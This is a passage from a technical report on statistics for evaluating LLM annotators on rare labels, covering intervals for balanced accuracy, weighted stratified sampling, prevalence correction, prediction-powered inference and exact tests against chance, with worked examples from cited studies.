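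Youden's J is the difference between two independent proportions, sensitivity and the false positive rate, so an interval for such a difference can be converted into one for balanced accuracy. Shan (2015), in *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Youden Index*, describes a "square-and-add" method that combines the Wilson limits of the two rates:

lower limit of J = J − √[(sens − lower sens)² + (upper FPR − FPR)²]

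upper limit of J = J + √[(upper sens − sens)² + (FPR − lower FPR)²]

Here FPR is the false positive rate, and "lower" and "upper" refer to Wilson limits. Adding one to each limit of J and halving the result gives the interval for balanced accuracy.

In the running example, the Wilson limits are 0.387 and 0.781 for sensitivity and 0.038 and 0.065 for the false positive rate. These limits give an interval of 0.34 to 0.73 for J and 0.67 to 0.87 for balanced accuracy, almost the same as the simple interval. For the work conversations, the simple interval is 0.470 to 0.494, but the Wilson limits give 0.47 to 0.81. All these figures were calculated for this report.

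Most papers on intervals for the Youden index, including Shan's, define the index as the highest value of J over all possible cut-offs on a continuous measurement, such as the level of a substance in the blood. Researchers who pick the best cut-off on a sample partly fit it to chance features of that sample, so the resulting J tends to be too high, and an interval has to allow for this. An LLM annotator that answers only "yes" or "no" has no cut-off to choose, but the problem returns if it gives a rating from 1 to 10 and the researcher decides where "yes" begins. For that case, Collot and colleagues advise choosing the cut-off on labelled data outside the golden set.

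A normal approximation can fail badly near the end of the scale. In Shan's simulations with 20 people in each group and a true index of 0.9, one bootstrap interval that relied on such an approximation never contained the true value in 5,000 samples. The square-and-add interval contained it more than 99% of the time, so it was wider than necessary.

### A posterior for balanced accuracy

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes which values are plausible before anyone looks at the data, and updates it to a posterior. *The balanced accuracy and its posterior distribution* (2010) introduced this approach for balanced accuracy, as a replacement for averaging accuracy over repeated splits of the data. Brodersen, Ong and colleagues, in *Evaluation of classification performance on small, imbalanced datasets*, the slides for a talk on this work, give the formulas. The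 steps are:

1. Give sensitivity and specificity a flat prior each, which treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally plausible.
2. Update each prior with the counts. Sensitivity then follows a Beta distribution, a standard family of distributions for proportions, with parameters (true positives + 1) and (false negatives + 1). Specificity follows one with parameters (true negatives + 1) and (false positives + 1).
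3. Combine them into a distribution for their mean. Its density at x is 2 ∫ f(2x − z) g(z) dz, where f and g are the densities of sensitivity and specificity. The easy way to do this is to draw 100,000 random values from each Beta distribution and average them in pairs.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

In the running example, the posterior distributions are Beta(13, 9) for sensitivity and Beta(932, 50) for specificity. Balanced accuracy has a posterior mean of 0.770 and a 95% interval of 0.67 to 0.87, consistent with the square-and-add method (calculated here).

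The prior matters more when there are very few positives. It has the same effect as adding one flagged and one missed positive to the data, and the work conversations contain only two real positives. The annotator flagged neither, so the observed score is 0.482, but the posterior mean is 0.605, with an interval from 0.48 to 0.83 (calculated here). The mean is above 0.5 because the flat prior has a mean sensitivity of 0.5, which raises the estimate. With so few positives, the interval and the raw counts are more informative than the posterior mean.

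In *Affective Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Mowla, Cano and colleagues (2020) recommend this posterior for classifiers that infer emotions from brain recordings. They use a public data set in which each person watched only 40 videos, so a score for one person is as uncertain as a score for a small segment. Of at least 170 earlier articles using the same data, only about 33 mentioned or considered class imbalance.

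### What the next sample would show

Lovell and colleagues use the same model to predict a classifier's score on another sample of a given size. In their example, a classifier labels 16 of 20 positives and 32 of 40 negatives correctly, for a balanced accuracy of 0.80. If those rates were the true ones, the score on a new sample of the same size would have a standard deviation of 0.055. Allowing for uncertainty about the true rates raises this to 0.078 (calculated here).

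The same reasoning applies when comparing an annotator's scores on two segments. Suppose each segment contains 20 positives and 980 negatives, and the annotator has the error rates of the running example on both. The difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.055 = 0.078, so the scores would be at least 0.05 apart about half the time and more than 0.15 apart about one time in twenty (calculated here).

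Lovell and colleagues also emphasize that these scores can take only certain values. With 20 positives and 40 negatives, there are 21 × 41 = 861 possible pairs of true-positive and true-negative counts, and 21 of them give a balanced accuracy of exactly 0.5. With 41 negatives, only flagging everything or flagging nothing gives exactly 0.5 (calculated here). They regard such jumps as a minor issue in practice, but in segments with one or two positives the possible scores are far apart. On a segment with two positives, an annotator with a specificity of about 0.965 can score only about 0.48, 0.73 or 0.98, depending on whether it flags none, one or both of them (calculated here). A table with many such segments will contain many scores just below 0.5, even if the annotator's sensitivity is 0.6 throughout.

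Changing the metric doesn't remove the uncertainty. Lovell and colleagues found a wide spread for the Matthews correlation coefficient and F1 as well. Simulations in *Statistical Inference of the Matthews Correlation Coefficient for Multiclass Classification* (2025) showed that intervals for the Matthews coefficient contained the true value less often in small, imbalanced samples. Lovell and colleagues argue that the absolute number of examples in each class matters, rather than the ratio between the classes.

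They conclude that when one class has few examples, uncertainty can easily exceed the differences between classifiers. They support this only with worked examples, which show that it can happen but not how often. Tötsch and Hoffmann (2021), in *Classifier uncertainty*, applied a similar model to classifiers from the scientific literature and a competition. They found surprisingly large uncertainties and concluded that some published classifiers may be misleading.

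### The two published judge comparisons

Collot and colleagues print the counts for their two pairs of judges without intervals, but the counts are enough to calculate standard errors. For the difference between two judges, the squared standard errors add up if the judges' errors are independent. (The figures in this part are calculated here.)

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Positives | 83 | 200 |
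| Standard error, judge A | 0.024 | 0.016 |
| Standard error, judge B | 0.028 | 0.014 |
| Difference in balanced accuracy | 0.061 | 0.0125 |
| Standard error of the difference | 0.037 | 0.021 |
| Difference in standard errors | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| 95% interval for the difference | −0.01 to 0.13 | −0.03 to 0.05 |

Both intervals include zero, so on this calculation neither golden set is large enough to establish that judge A has the higher balanced accuracy, even though each contains 1,000 items. To have an 80% chance of detecting differences of this size at the 5% significance level, a team would need about 230 positives in case 1 and 4,400 in case 2, with the same ratio of negatives to positives as before.

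However, the two judges in each case labelled the same golden set, so their errors are probably not independent. Some violations are obvious and both judges catch them, while others are subtle and both miss them. A sample with many subtle violations lowers both scores, and this shared bad luck cancels in the difference. Only the items on which the judges disagree contribute to it. If judge A alone catches b of the positives and judge B alone catches c, the difference in sensitivity is (b − c)/positives and its variance is

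[b + c − (b − c)²/positives] / positives²

The same formula applies to the negatives, and the variance of the difference in balanced accuracy is a quarter of the sum.

In case 1, b − c is always 16, but b + c depends on how many violations both judges catch. If judge A flags every response that judge B flags, the difference is 2.8 standard errors from zero. If their flags overlap as little as the counts allow, it is 1.4. In case 2, the difference is between 0.5 and 1.5 standard errors from zero, so it remains uncertain however the labels overlap. The published totals can't narrow the range for case 1, but a team with both judges' labels for each item can count b and c directly.

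## Drawing the labelled sample and estimating prevalence

At 1% prevalence, a team would have to label about 9,600 random items to find enough positives for an interval of ±0.05 on balanced accuracy. Few teams can label that many, so they oversample items they expect to be positive. This greatly reduces the labelling needed, but the sample no longer resembles the population, and some of the rates computed from it are wrong unless the team corrects for how it chose the items.

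The correction gives each labelled item a weight of one divided by its probability of selection. If people label 200 items out of a group of 500, each item had a probability of 0.4 and stands for 2.5 items. Weighted sensitivity is then

sensitivity = total weight of the flagged positives / total weight of all positives

and the other rates follow in the same way. This works only if every item had some chance of selection and the team knows what that chance was. How much needs correcting depends on the design.

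| How the team chooses items | Rates it can read off directly | Rates that need correcting |
|---|---|---|
| At random | all | none |
| At random within the flagged and the unflagged items | precision, share of positives among unflagged items | sensitivity, specificity, balanced accuracy, prevalence |
| By keyword or a second model | none | all |
| At random within known positives and known negatives | sensitivity, specificity, balanced accuracy | precision and flag rate, which need an outside figure for prevalence |

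The last design suits a team that already has a pool of labelled items. Brabec and colleagues argue that such a test set need not have the same share of positives as the real data. Sensitivity and the false positive rate carry over, and precision at any prevalence follows from them:

precision = sensitivity × prevalence / (sensitivity × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

Their example classifier has a sensitivity of 0.6 and a false positive rate of 0.001. Its precision is 0.985 at a prevalence of 10%, but 0.375 at 0.1% and 0.057 at 0.01% (calculated here). They also prove that, at any prevalence, the error in precision is at most the larger of the relative errors in sensitivity and the false positive rate.

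All this assumes that the positives in the pool are a random draw from all positives. Positives found through user complaints or by an earlier classifier are probably easier to spot than the rest.

### Sampling by the annotator's own flags

Most teams have no such pool, but they do have the annotator's output. Suppose an LLM annotator labels 10,000 items and flags 500. People then label 200 of the flagged items and find 60 positives, and label 200 of the 9,500 unflagged items and find none. (The example is invented, and its figures are calculated here.)

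The design found 60 positives among 400 labelled items, whereas a random sample would have needed about 4,000 items to find as many at the 1.5% prevalence these labels suggest. It also gives precision directly, as 60/200 = 0.30. The other rates need weights because each labelled item represents 2.5 items in the flagged group and 47.5 in the unflagged group.

| | Labelled items, unweighted | Weighted, no positives among the unflagged | Weighted, 1.5% of the unflagged positive |
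|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 15% | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| Precision | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Sensitivity | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.51 |
| Specificity | 0.59 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

Weighting corrects specificity but leaves estimated sensitivity at 1.0, because people found no positives among the 200 unflagged items they checked. There could still be some among all 9,500 unflagged items. If 1.5% of them were positive, a random sample of 200 would contain none about 5% of the time, so 1.5% is a reasonable upper limit. (Dividing 3 by the number of items checked gives approximately the same limit.) At that rate there would be about 142 missed positives, compared with an estimated 150 positives among the flagged items, and sensitivity would be 150/292, or about 0.51. The labels are therefore compatible with a sensitivity anywhere from about 0.51 to 1.0.

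A single missed positive among the 200 would have lowered sensitivity from 1.0 to 0.76, because it would have represented 47.5 items, the same total as 19 sampled positives from the flagged group. Even if the 150 were exactly right, the 95% Wilson limits for 1 in 200 would put sensitivity between 0.36 and 0.95.

Labelling more flagged items would barely improve the estimate of sensitivity. To show that sensitivity is at least 0.9, people would have to check about 1,700 unflagged items and find no positives. Measuring sensitivity for a rare label requires many such checks, even when items are sampled by flag.

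### Keywords and second models

A team can look for missed positives with a tool other than the annotator, such as a list of keywords or another language model, but the positives it finds may not be representative. Suppose that half of all positives contain an obvious keyword, and the annotator flags 90% of those but only 30% of the others. Its sensitivity is 0.60, but a sample of keyword matches would give an estimate of 0.90. A second language model may also inflate the estimate if it misses the same subtle cases as the annotator.

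The remedy is to treat the matches and non-matches as separate strata and label some of each. In the 10,000-item example, suppose a second model marks 500 of the 9,500 unflagged items as suspicious. People label 200 of these and find 20 positives, which suggests that the 500 contain about 50. The annotator's sensitivity is then at most about 150/(150 + 50) = 0.75, whatever the other 9,000 unflagged items contain. Enrichment can show with few labels that an annotator misses positives, but establishing that it misses few requires labels from those 9,000 items.

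*Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (Gligoric, Zrnic and colleagues, 2025) uses the annotator's confidence to decide which items people should label, while keeping the resulting confidence intervals valid. In three tasks, on politeness, stance and bias in texts, the method reduced the number of human labels needed by more than 25%. For rare labels, a team can also use confidence scores to check a larger share of the unflagged items that the annotator was least sure about, but this doesn't help with positives that the annotator confidently misses.

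### A sample of platform rules

In *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026) used their classifier's output to choose which passages to label by hand. The classifier, GPT-4.1, assigned passages from the terms and conditions of 31 large online services to the categories that the European Union uses for content moderation decisions. Fewer than 4% of the possible passage-category pairs were positive. To check the classifier, one of the researchers labelled 60 passages to which it had assigned at least one category and 15 to which it had assigned none. They reasoned that a random sample would contain too few positives to estimate precision, and that a sample of only flagged passages would make recall impossible to measure.

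Precision was 0.617 and recall was 1 for deciding whether a passage belongs to any category. That recall is the same kind of result as the sensitivity of 1.0 in the 10,000-item example, and it is based on 15 unflagged passages. Finding no positives among 15 is compatible with up to 18% of unflagged passages being positive (calculated here). If the full collection had as many unflagged passages as flagged ones, recall could be as low as 0.77, and with four times as many it could be as low as 0.46.

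Ranucci and colleagues warn that little can be inferred about recall from the 15 passages and that all their figures describe the sample, not the collection. They also decline to treat a single annotator's labels as a gold standard, and use the classifier only for exploration.

For individual categories, precision was 0.298 and recall 0.425, while accuracy was 0.940, which the paper calls uninformative. These figures imply 40 positives among 1,050 pairs, of which the classifier found 17 (calculated here). That is an average of fewer than three positives for each of the 14 categories scored. All 40 come from passages that the classifier had assigned to at least one category, so even this lower recall excludes any positives it missed in unflagged passages.

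### A sample of translations

Metzger (2026), in *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, had a much larger sample and known selection probabilities. Three language models translated 15,493 passages of Pali, the language of the oldest complete Buddhist canon, which gave 46,479 translations. Metzger ranked them by a preliminary risk score, took all of the top 500 and drew 500 from each of five lower strata. A panel of three LLM judges, which could see a published English translation, then looked for major errors. (The counts of errors are calculated here from the published rates.)

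| Risk stratum | Translations | Labelled | Major errors found | Estimated major errors in stratum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 500 | 500 | 500 | 140 | 140 |
| Rest of the top 20% | 8,796 | 500 | 23 | 405 |
| 20–40% | 9,296 | 500 | 17 | 316 |
| 40–60% | 9,296 | 500 | 7 | 130 |
| 60–80% | 9,296 | 500 | 11 | 205 |
| Bottom 20% | 9,295 | 500 | 9 | 167 |
| All | 46,479 | 3,000 | 207 | 1,363 |

In the sample, 6.9% of translations had a major error. After weighting, the estimate for the full set is 2.9%. The top 500 translations accounted for two thirds of the errors in the sample but only a tenth of the estimated total.

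The effect on sensitivity is larger. If a team reviewed the 20% of translations with the highest risk scores, it would catch an estimated 40% of major errors. Without weights, the estimate would have been 79%, because 163 of the 207 major errors in the sample come from the two strata that make up that 20% (calculated here).

Metzger also labelled 500 translations by hand to check the panel. This set over-represents difficult cases, such as translations on which two groups of scoring models disagreed, and Metzger doesn't use it to estimate prevalence. The panel caught 185 of the 190 errors in it, a sensitivity of 0.97. That figure also needs weighting, because Metzger chose many of the items by the panel's verdict. The panel flagged 57% of the hand-labelled set but only about 12% of the full set. Weighting the flagged and unflagged translations to match the full set lowers the sensitivity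 to about 0.79 (calculated here). This estimate is rough because Metzger also over-sampled hard cases within both groups. The 5 missed errors lower it so much because they come from the unflagged group, which is much the larger in the full set.

### Correcting the flag rate

Often the researcher doesn't want the annotator's score for its own sake, but wants to know how common the property is. The flag rate is a biased answer, and the correction that Lee and colleagues recommend goes back to W. J. Rogan and B. Gladen, who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests:

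corrected prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The numerator is the flag rate minus the false positive rate, and the denominator is Youden's J. For the running example, with a flag rate of 0.061, a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.95, it gives 0.011/0.55 = 2.0%, which is the true figure. The result changes greatly if the specificity is slightly off, however. (The table is calculated here, with the flag rate fixed at 0.061.)

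| Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected prevalence | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.2% | 0.770 |
| 0.60 | 0.95 | 2.0% | 0.775 |
| 0.60 | 0.96 | 3.8% | 0.780 |
| 0.50 | 0.95 | 2.4% | 0.725 |
| 0.70 | 0.95 | 1.7% | 0.825 |

An error of 0.01 in specificity changes the corrected prevalence by about 1.8 percentage points, which is almost as large as the true prevalence, but it hardly changes balanced accuracy. An error of 0.1 in sensitivity changes the corrected prevalence by less than half a percentage point, though it affects balanced accuracy far more.

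*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction and shows the same pattern. It compared criticisms of scientific papers by human and AI reviewers, with a language model judging whether two reviewers had made the same point. The judge had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. The correction changed a raw rate of about 20% by less than one percentage point, but made larger changes to raw rates of around 5 to 8%. With these error rates, a raw 5% becomes 2.1% and a raw 8% becomes 5.7% (calculated here). If the specificity were 95%, the raw 5% would consist entirely of false positives.

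Lee and colleagues, in the version of their paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, give the variance of the corrected figure. With x for the corrected prevalence and y for the flag rate, it is

variance = [y(1 − y)/n + (1 − x)² × spec(1 − spec)/negatives + x² × sens(1 − sens)/positives] / J²

where n is the number of items that only the annotator has labelled. Rarity enters through the weights (1 − x)² and x². At a prevalence of 2%, the term for specificity has a weight of 0.96 and the term for sensitivity a weight of 0.0004.

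Suppose the annotator from the running example labels 100,000 further items, and the human labels are still the original 20 positives and 980 negatives. The standard error of the corrected prevalence is 1.3 percentage points. Uncertainty about specificity accounts for 90% of the variance, uncertainty about sensitivity for 9%, and chance variation in the flag rate for 1% (calculated here). With the same human labels, the 20 positives accounted for 99.6% of the variance in balanced accuracy.

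To compute a confidence interval, Lee and colleagues add one success and one failure to the counts behind sensitivity and specificity, make a similar adjustment to the flag rate, and cut the interval off at 0 and 1. In the running example, the 95% interval runs from 0 to 4.6% (calculated here). In their simulations, with a judge of sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7, these intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time, while intervals around the raw flag rate almost never did. They also tested the method on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, and coverage was between 95% and 99%. Those intervals were 0.18 to 0.27 wide, which may be tolerable for a win rate but would be useless for a property found in 2% of items.

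The correction can also fail completely. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an LLM judge that checked conversations with a commercial transaction agent and flagged nothing in one batch, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. With a flag rate of zero, the numerator is specificity minus one, so the corrected prevalence can't be above zero, and no other formula could recover the defects from those labels. When the judge did flag something, the study estimated that true defects were three to six times as common as flags, but it presents this as only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Its sensitivity of about 0.2 came from counting kinds of defect, whereas the flag rate came from counting conversation turns.

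With few labelled negatives, the corrected rate may be no more accurate than the raw one. Fiedler cites a 2003 analysis by Greiner showing that the corrected rate can have the larger mean squared error. In the running example, the raw flag rate is 4.1 points too high. If people had labelled only 100 negatives instead of 980, the standard error of the corrected rate would be 3.9 points, so the correction would replace a known upward bias with random error of almost the same size (calculated here).

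### When human labels alone do better

A team with human labels for 1,000 randomly chosen items could also ignore the annotator and estimate prevalence from those labels alone. Twenty are positive, so the estimate is 2.0%, with a standard error of 0.44 percentage points. The corrected estimate had a standard error of 1.3 points, so using the annotator on 100,000 more items roughly tripled the standard error.

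Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when the correction beats human labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal and the annotator can label an unlimited number of items, both rates must exceed about 0.85 at a prevalence of 50%, and 0.98 at a prevalence of 2%. With the running example's sensitivity of 0.60, specificity would have to be almost 0.998 (all calculated here from their condition). None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, though the strongest came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini met it.

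Prediction-powered inference is a different way to combine the two kinds of label. It starts from the annotator's flag rate on the large set and adds the average difference between human and annotator labels in the small one:

estimate = flag rate in the large set + (share of positives − flag rate) in the labelled sample

In the running example this is 0.061 + (0.020 − 0.061) = 0.020. The method never estimates sensitivity or specificity, so it doesn't divide by J. A refined version, PPI++, starts from the human labels instead and lets the annotator adjust them only as far as it has proved informative:

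estimate = share of positives in the labelled sample + λ × (flag rate in the large set − flag rate in the labelled sample)

The researcher chooses λ to minimize the variance. If the annotator is uninformative, λ is close to zero and the estimate falls back on the human labels. (The standard errors below are calculated here for 1,000 random human labels and an unlimited number of annotator labels.)

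| Method | Standard error at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.44 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 1.30 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.74 points |
| PPI++, with λ = 0.19 | 0.42 points |

PPI++ is the only estimator that improves on using the human labels alone, and the gain is equivalent to about 115 more human labels. An annotator with a balanced accuracy of 0.775 therefore adds very little to a prevalence estimate when the label is this rare.

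Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that the ranking of the last three methods holds in general. For large random samples, prediction-powered inference always has lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction unless the judge is perfect, and with the best λ, PPI++ has the lowest variance possible without further assumptions. In their simulations with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.6, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++. They also estimated how often people on Chatbot Arena preferred one model to another, using human labels for a tenth of the votes. The 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 with the Rogan–Gladen correction. The lowest prevalence they simulated was 10%, so their experiments don't show how well the intervals work for rarer labels.

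Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their estimator can have the higher variance, but they defend it because the Rogan–Gladen correction needs only the same sensitivity and specificity in the labelled sample as in the large set. Prediction-powered inference needs the two to have the same prevalence. In a simulation, they held the true prevalence in the large set at 50% and varied it in the labelled sample from 25% to 75%. Only their estimator stayed unbiased.

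Enriched samples break this requirement by design. If half of the labelled items were positive and the researcher treated them as a random sample, prediction-powered inference would estimate the prevalence in the running example as 0.061 + (0.500 − 0.325) = 23.6%, instead of 2.0% (calculated here). But the researcher usually knows how the sample was enriched and can remove the bias by weighting the labelled items by their selection probabilities. The bias is therefore a problem mainly when the labels come from another data set, where those probabilities are unknown.

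With such reused labels, the Rogan–Gladen correction assumes that the annotator makes errors at the same rates on the new data. That assumption failed in Fiedler's comparison of two models on biology questions, where the correction widened a false gap between them. In the same paper's simulations, PPI++ with labels from each model remained reliable even when the judge's error rates differed between the models. On balance, PPI++ with fresh random labels is the safer choice for a rare property. The Rogan–Gladen correction is suited to cases where fresh labels are unavailable and there is good evidence that specificity is the same on the new data.

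### Positives or negatives

A team that does use the Rogan–Gladen correction can choose how many labelled positives and negatives to collect. Lee and colleagues propose an adaptive rule. People first label a small pilot, for instance ten items of each class, to get rough values for the two error rates. The remaining labels are then divided so that

negatives / positives ≈ (1/flag rate − 1) × √[(1 − specificity)/(1 − sensitivity)]

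With the rates of the running example the ratio is 5.4, or 155 positives and 845 negatives out of 1,000. The table compares this with a random sample and an equal split. (The standard errors are calculated here, again with an unlimited number of annotator labels.)

| Design | Positives | Negatives | Standard error of corrected prevalence | Standard error of balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
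| Random sample | 20 | 980 | 1.30 points | 0.055 |
| Adaptive rule | 155 | 845 | 1.34 points | 0.020 |
| Equal split | 500 | 500 | 1.74 points | 0.012 |

The adaptive rule is clearly better than an equal split for estimating prevalence, as it was in Lee and colleagues' simulations. It does slightly worse than the random sample because it assumes that sensitivity and specificity are both close to 1, which would make the flag rate close to the prevalence. Here the flag rate is three times the prevalence, so the rule selects more positives than are useful for the correction. The best split would have about 44 positives.

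The two right-hand columns show that going from the random sample to the equal split cuts the standard error of balanced accuracy by more than three quarters but raises that of the prevalence by a third. When a label is rare, the precision of balanced accuracy is limited by how well the team knows the annotator's sensitivity, while the precision of a corrected prevalence depends mostly on how well it knows the specificity. An enriched sample that is excellent for choosing between two annotators can therefore give a poor estimate of how common the behaviour is.

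The adaptive split still has an advantage, because it loses almost no precision on prevalence and makes balanced accuracy nearly three times as precise. But at 2% prevalence, people would have to read about 7,750 random items to find the 155 positives it needs, and counting the positives among those items would already give the prevalence to within about 0.3 percentage points (calculated here).

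## What a comparison with 0.5 can and cannot show

With a labelled sample, a team can first check whether the annotator's balanced accuracy exceeds 0.5, the expected score for guessing. This comparison needs a statistical test, because a score from one sample can fall on either side of 0.5 by luck. Even an annotator that passes the test may be of little use.

### The hypothesis behind the threshold

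A true balanced accuracy of 0.5 means that sensitivity equals the false positive rate, so the annotator's flags are independent of the reference labels. This independence is the null hypothesis in a test against 0.5. Rejecting it in favour of a score above 0.5 shows that the annotator flags positives at a higher rate than negatives, but not how much higher.

*Statistical independence for the evaluation of classifier-based diagnosis* (Olivetti, Greiner and Avesani, 2014) recommends testing for independence because the usual metrics, including J, ignore the size of the test set. In one of its examples, a classifier identifies all 10 patients and wrongly flags 10 of 90 healthy people; in another, every count is a fifth as large. Balanced accuracy is 0.944 in both, but the chance of random flags doing as well is 1 in 94 million in the larger set and 1 in 32 in the smaller one (calculated here).

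Whether a score exceeds 0.5 depends on how many positives the annotator catches compared with what the same number of random flags would catch on average:

expected true positives = flags × positives / items

balanced accuracy = 0.5 + (true positives − expected true positives) × items / (2 × positives × negatives)

The second line rearranges a formula that *The Dutch Draw* (van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues, 2022) derives for classifiers that flag items at random. In the running example, random flags would catch 1.22 positives on average, so an annotator that catches two scores above 0.5. A guessing annotator catches two or more 35% of the time (calculated here).

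### Fisher's exact test and the permutation test

When the numbers of items, positives and flags are fixed, the number of true positives determines the numbers of false positives, false negatives and true negatives. If the flags are random, the number of true positives follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. Fisher's exact test adds up the probabilities of the observed number of true positives and all higher numbers to get the one-sided p-value, the chance that random flagging would catch at least as many positives.

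Nyssen (1998), in *Interpretation of Pattern Classification Results, Obtained from a Test Set*, gives an exact test of random classification for any number of classes and notes that with two classes it is the same as Fisher's test. The Python library SciPy has a function for Fisher's test. The function's description, in Master of Neuroscience Wiki's *Fisher Exact Test*, gives the null hypothesis as an odds ratio of one, which means that sensitivity equals the false positive rate. The function is two-sided by default, so a team testing whether an annotator beats chance has to select the one-sided version.

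When the number of flags is fixed, each additional true positive raises balanced accuracy by the same amount, so testing balanced accuracy gives the same p-value as testing the number of true positives. Accuracy, F1 and the Matthews coefficient also rise with every true positive, so they give that same p-value too. A team therefore can't make a result more significant by switching between these metrics.

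A permutation test reaches the same result by simulation:

1. Compute balanced accuracy with the real reference labels.
2. Shuffle the reference labels among the items and leave the annotator's flags in place. This keeps the numbers of positives and flags but breaks any link between them.
3. Compute balanced accuracy again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 10,000. The scores form the null distribution.
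5. Count the shuffles that scored at least as high as the real labels, add one, and divide by the number of shuffles plus one. The result is the p-value.

The formula in the last step comes from *Advancing EEG-based assessment of consciousness and cognition in prolonged disorders of consciousness*, a study of brain recordings. The study used 100 shuffles, which can't give a p-value below 1/101, and each shuffle required retraining the classifier. An LLM annotator has already produced its labels, so shuffling requires no further calls to the model.

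Fisher's test is equivalent to going through every possible shuffle, so it is the simpler choice for a single score. The permutation test is more flexible. Ali and Olivetti point out in *Classification-based Tests for Neuroimaging Data Analysis* that it works with any measure of performance. It can also allow for items that aren't independent. If several positives come from one conversation, shuffling single messages makes the null distribution too narrow, so a team should move each conversation's labels as a block where conversation lengths allow it.

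Fisher's test also works without weights on some enriched samples. If a team labels random items from both the flagged and unflagged groups, then under the null hypothesis both groups contain the same share of positives. In the earlier example with 10,000 items, people found 60 positives among 200 flagged items and none among 200 unflagged ones. Chance can't plausibly explain that difference, but the annotator's sensitivity could still be anywhere from about 0.51 to 1.0.

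### Four positives in 200 items

Suppose that a segment has 200 items, 4 of them positive, and that an annotator flags 40. (The example is invented, and its figures are calculated here.) There are 64,684,950 ways to choose which 4 of the 200 items are positive, and under the null hypothesis they are all equally likely. In 26,294,360 of them, or 40.7%, all four positives are among the 160 unflagged items, so the annotator catches none. The general formula is

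probability of k true positives = C(40, k) × C(160, 4 − k) / C(200, 4)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The table gives the full null distribution, and the one for an annotator that flags only 4 items.

| Positives caught | Score with 40 flags | Probability | Score with 4 flags | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.398 | 40.7% | 0.490 | 92.2% |
| 1 | 0.526 | 41.4% | 0.617 | 7.6% |
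| 2 | 0.653 | 15.3% | 0.745 | 0.2% |
| 3 | 0.781 | 2.4% | 0.872 | under 0.01% |
| 4 | 0.908 | 0.1% | 1.000 | under 0.01% |

With 40 flags, the guessing annotator scores above 0.5 in 59% of shuffles, because it catches 0.8 positives on average and catching just one puts it above 0.5. Catching two gives a score of 0.653, but 18% of shuffles score at least that high. It must catch at least three to reach the one-sided 5% level, and catching three gives a score of 0.781 with a p-value of 0.026.

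An annotator that flags 4 items at random scores just below 0.5 in 92% of shuffles. Its average is still 0.5 because catching one positive raises the score to 0.617. An annotator that flags all but 4 random items shows the opposite pattern, scoring 0.510 in 92% of shuffles. A guessing annotator can therefore score above 0.5 about 8%, 59% or 92% of the time, depending only on how many items it flags.

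The same calculation applies to the table of four topics from the beginning. On the 250 work conversations, 2 of them positive, configuration A scored 0.482 and configuration B scored 0.734. Each flagged nine conversations. Flagging nine at random would give A's score 93% of the time and B's score or better 7% of the time (calculated here), so B's result isn't significant at the 5% level. The programming conversations include only one positive, so the p-value for catching it would be the share of conversations flagged.

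More positives make the null distribution smoother and narrower. If f is the flag rate, its standard deviation is approximately

½ √[f(1 − f) × (1/positives + 1/negatives)]

A common shortcut is to treat the distribution as normal and require a score 1.645 standard deviations above 0.5. For the running example, with 20 positives and a flag rate of 0.061, that gives a threshold of 0.544. But a guessing annotator passes this threshold in 12% of samples, because catching three positives is enough to score 0.545. The exact test requires four, a score of 0.571 (calculated here). The annotator in the example caught 12, and the chance of doing that by guessing is below one in a billion.

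### A precedent from brain research

Neuroscientists faced the same problem when they began to train classifiers on brain signals, for example to predict which picture a person was looking at. Combrisson and Jerbi (2015), in *Exceeding chance level by chance*, criticized studies that treated 50% as the score to beat for two classes, however small the sample. They generated 100 data sets of pure noise, divided each at random into classes and trained standard classifiers on them. With fewer than 100 samples, accuracy could reach 70% on two classes that didn't differ. Brain recordings from before the stimulus, which couldn't contain the answer, gave similar results. Changing the number of rounds of training and testing, or repeating the procedure, didn't prevent these high scores.

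They recommend either a permutation test or a threshold from the binomial distribution. If a classifier guesses among c classes, the chance that it labels at least z of n items correctly is

sum over i from z to n of C(n, i) × (1/c)^i × (1 − 1/c)^(n − i)

In their table, the lowest significant accuracy for two classes at the 5% significance level is 70% for 20 items, 58% for 100, 56% for 200 and 53.6% for 500. Recent studies still use these thresholds, including *Machine learning classification of active viewing of pain and non-pain images* (Mari, Ali and colleagues, 2025) and *Investigating singing imagery as an additional or alternative control task* (Mohammadpour and Power, 2026).

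The thresholds don't carry over to balanced accuracy when the classes are unequal, because the formula assumes that every item counts equally and that a guess is right half the time. It suits a sample like the one in *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers* (Kassraian-Fard, Matthis and colleagues, 2016), which had 77 people with autism and 77 without after data were discarded to equalize the classes. In the segment with 4 positives among 200 items, each positive counts as much as 49 negatives. An annotator that guesses exceeds the 56% threshold for 200 items in 8% of samples if it flags 4 items, 18% if it flags 40 and 31% if it flags 100 (calculated here). By the earlier formula for effective sample size, this segment is as informative as about 16 items with equal classes, and the threshold for 20 such items is 70%.

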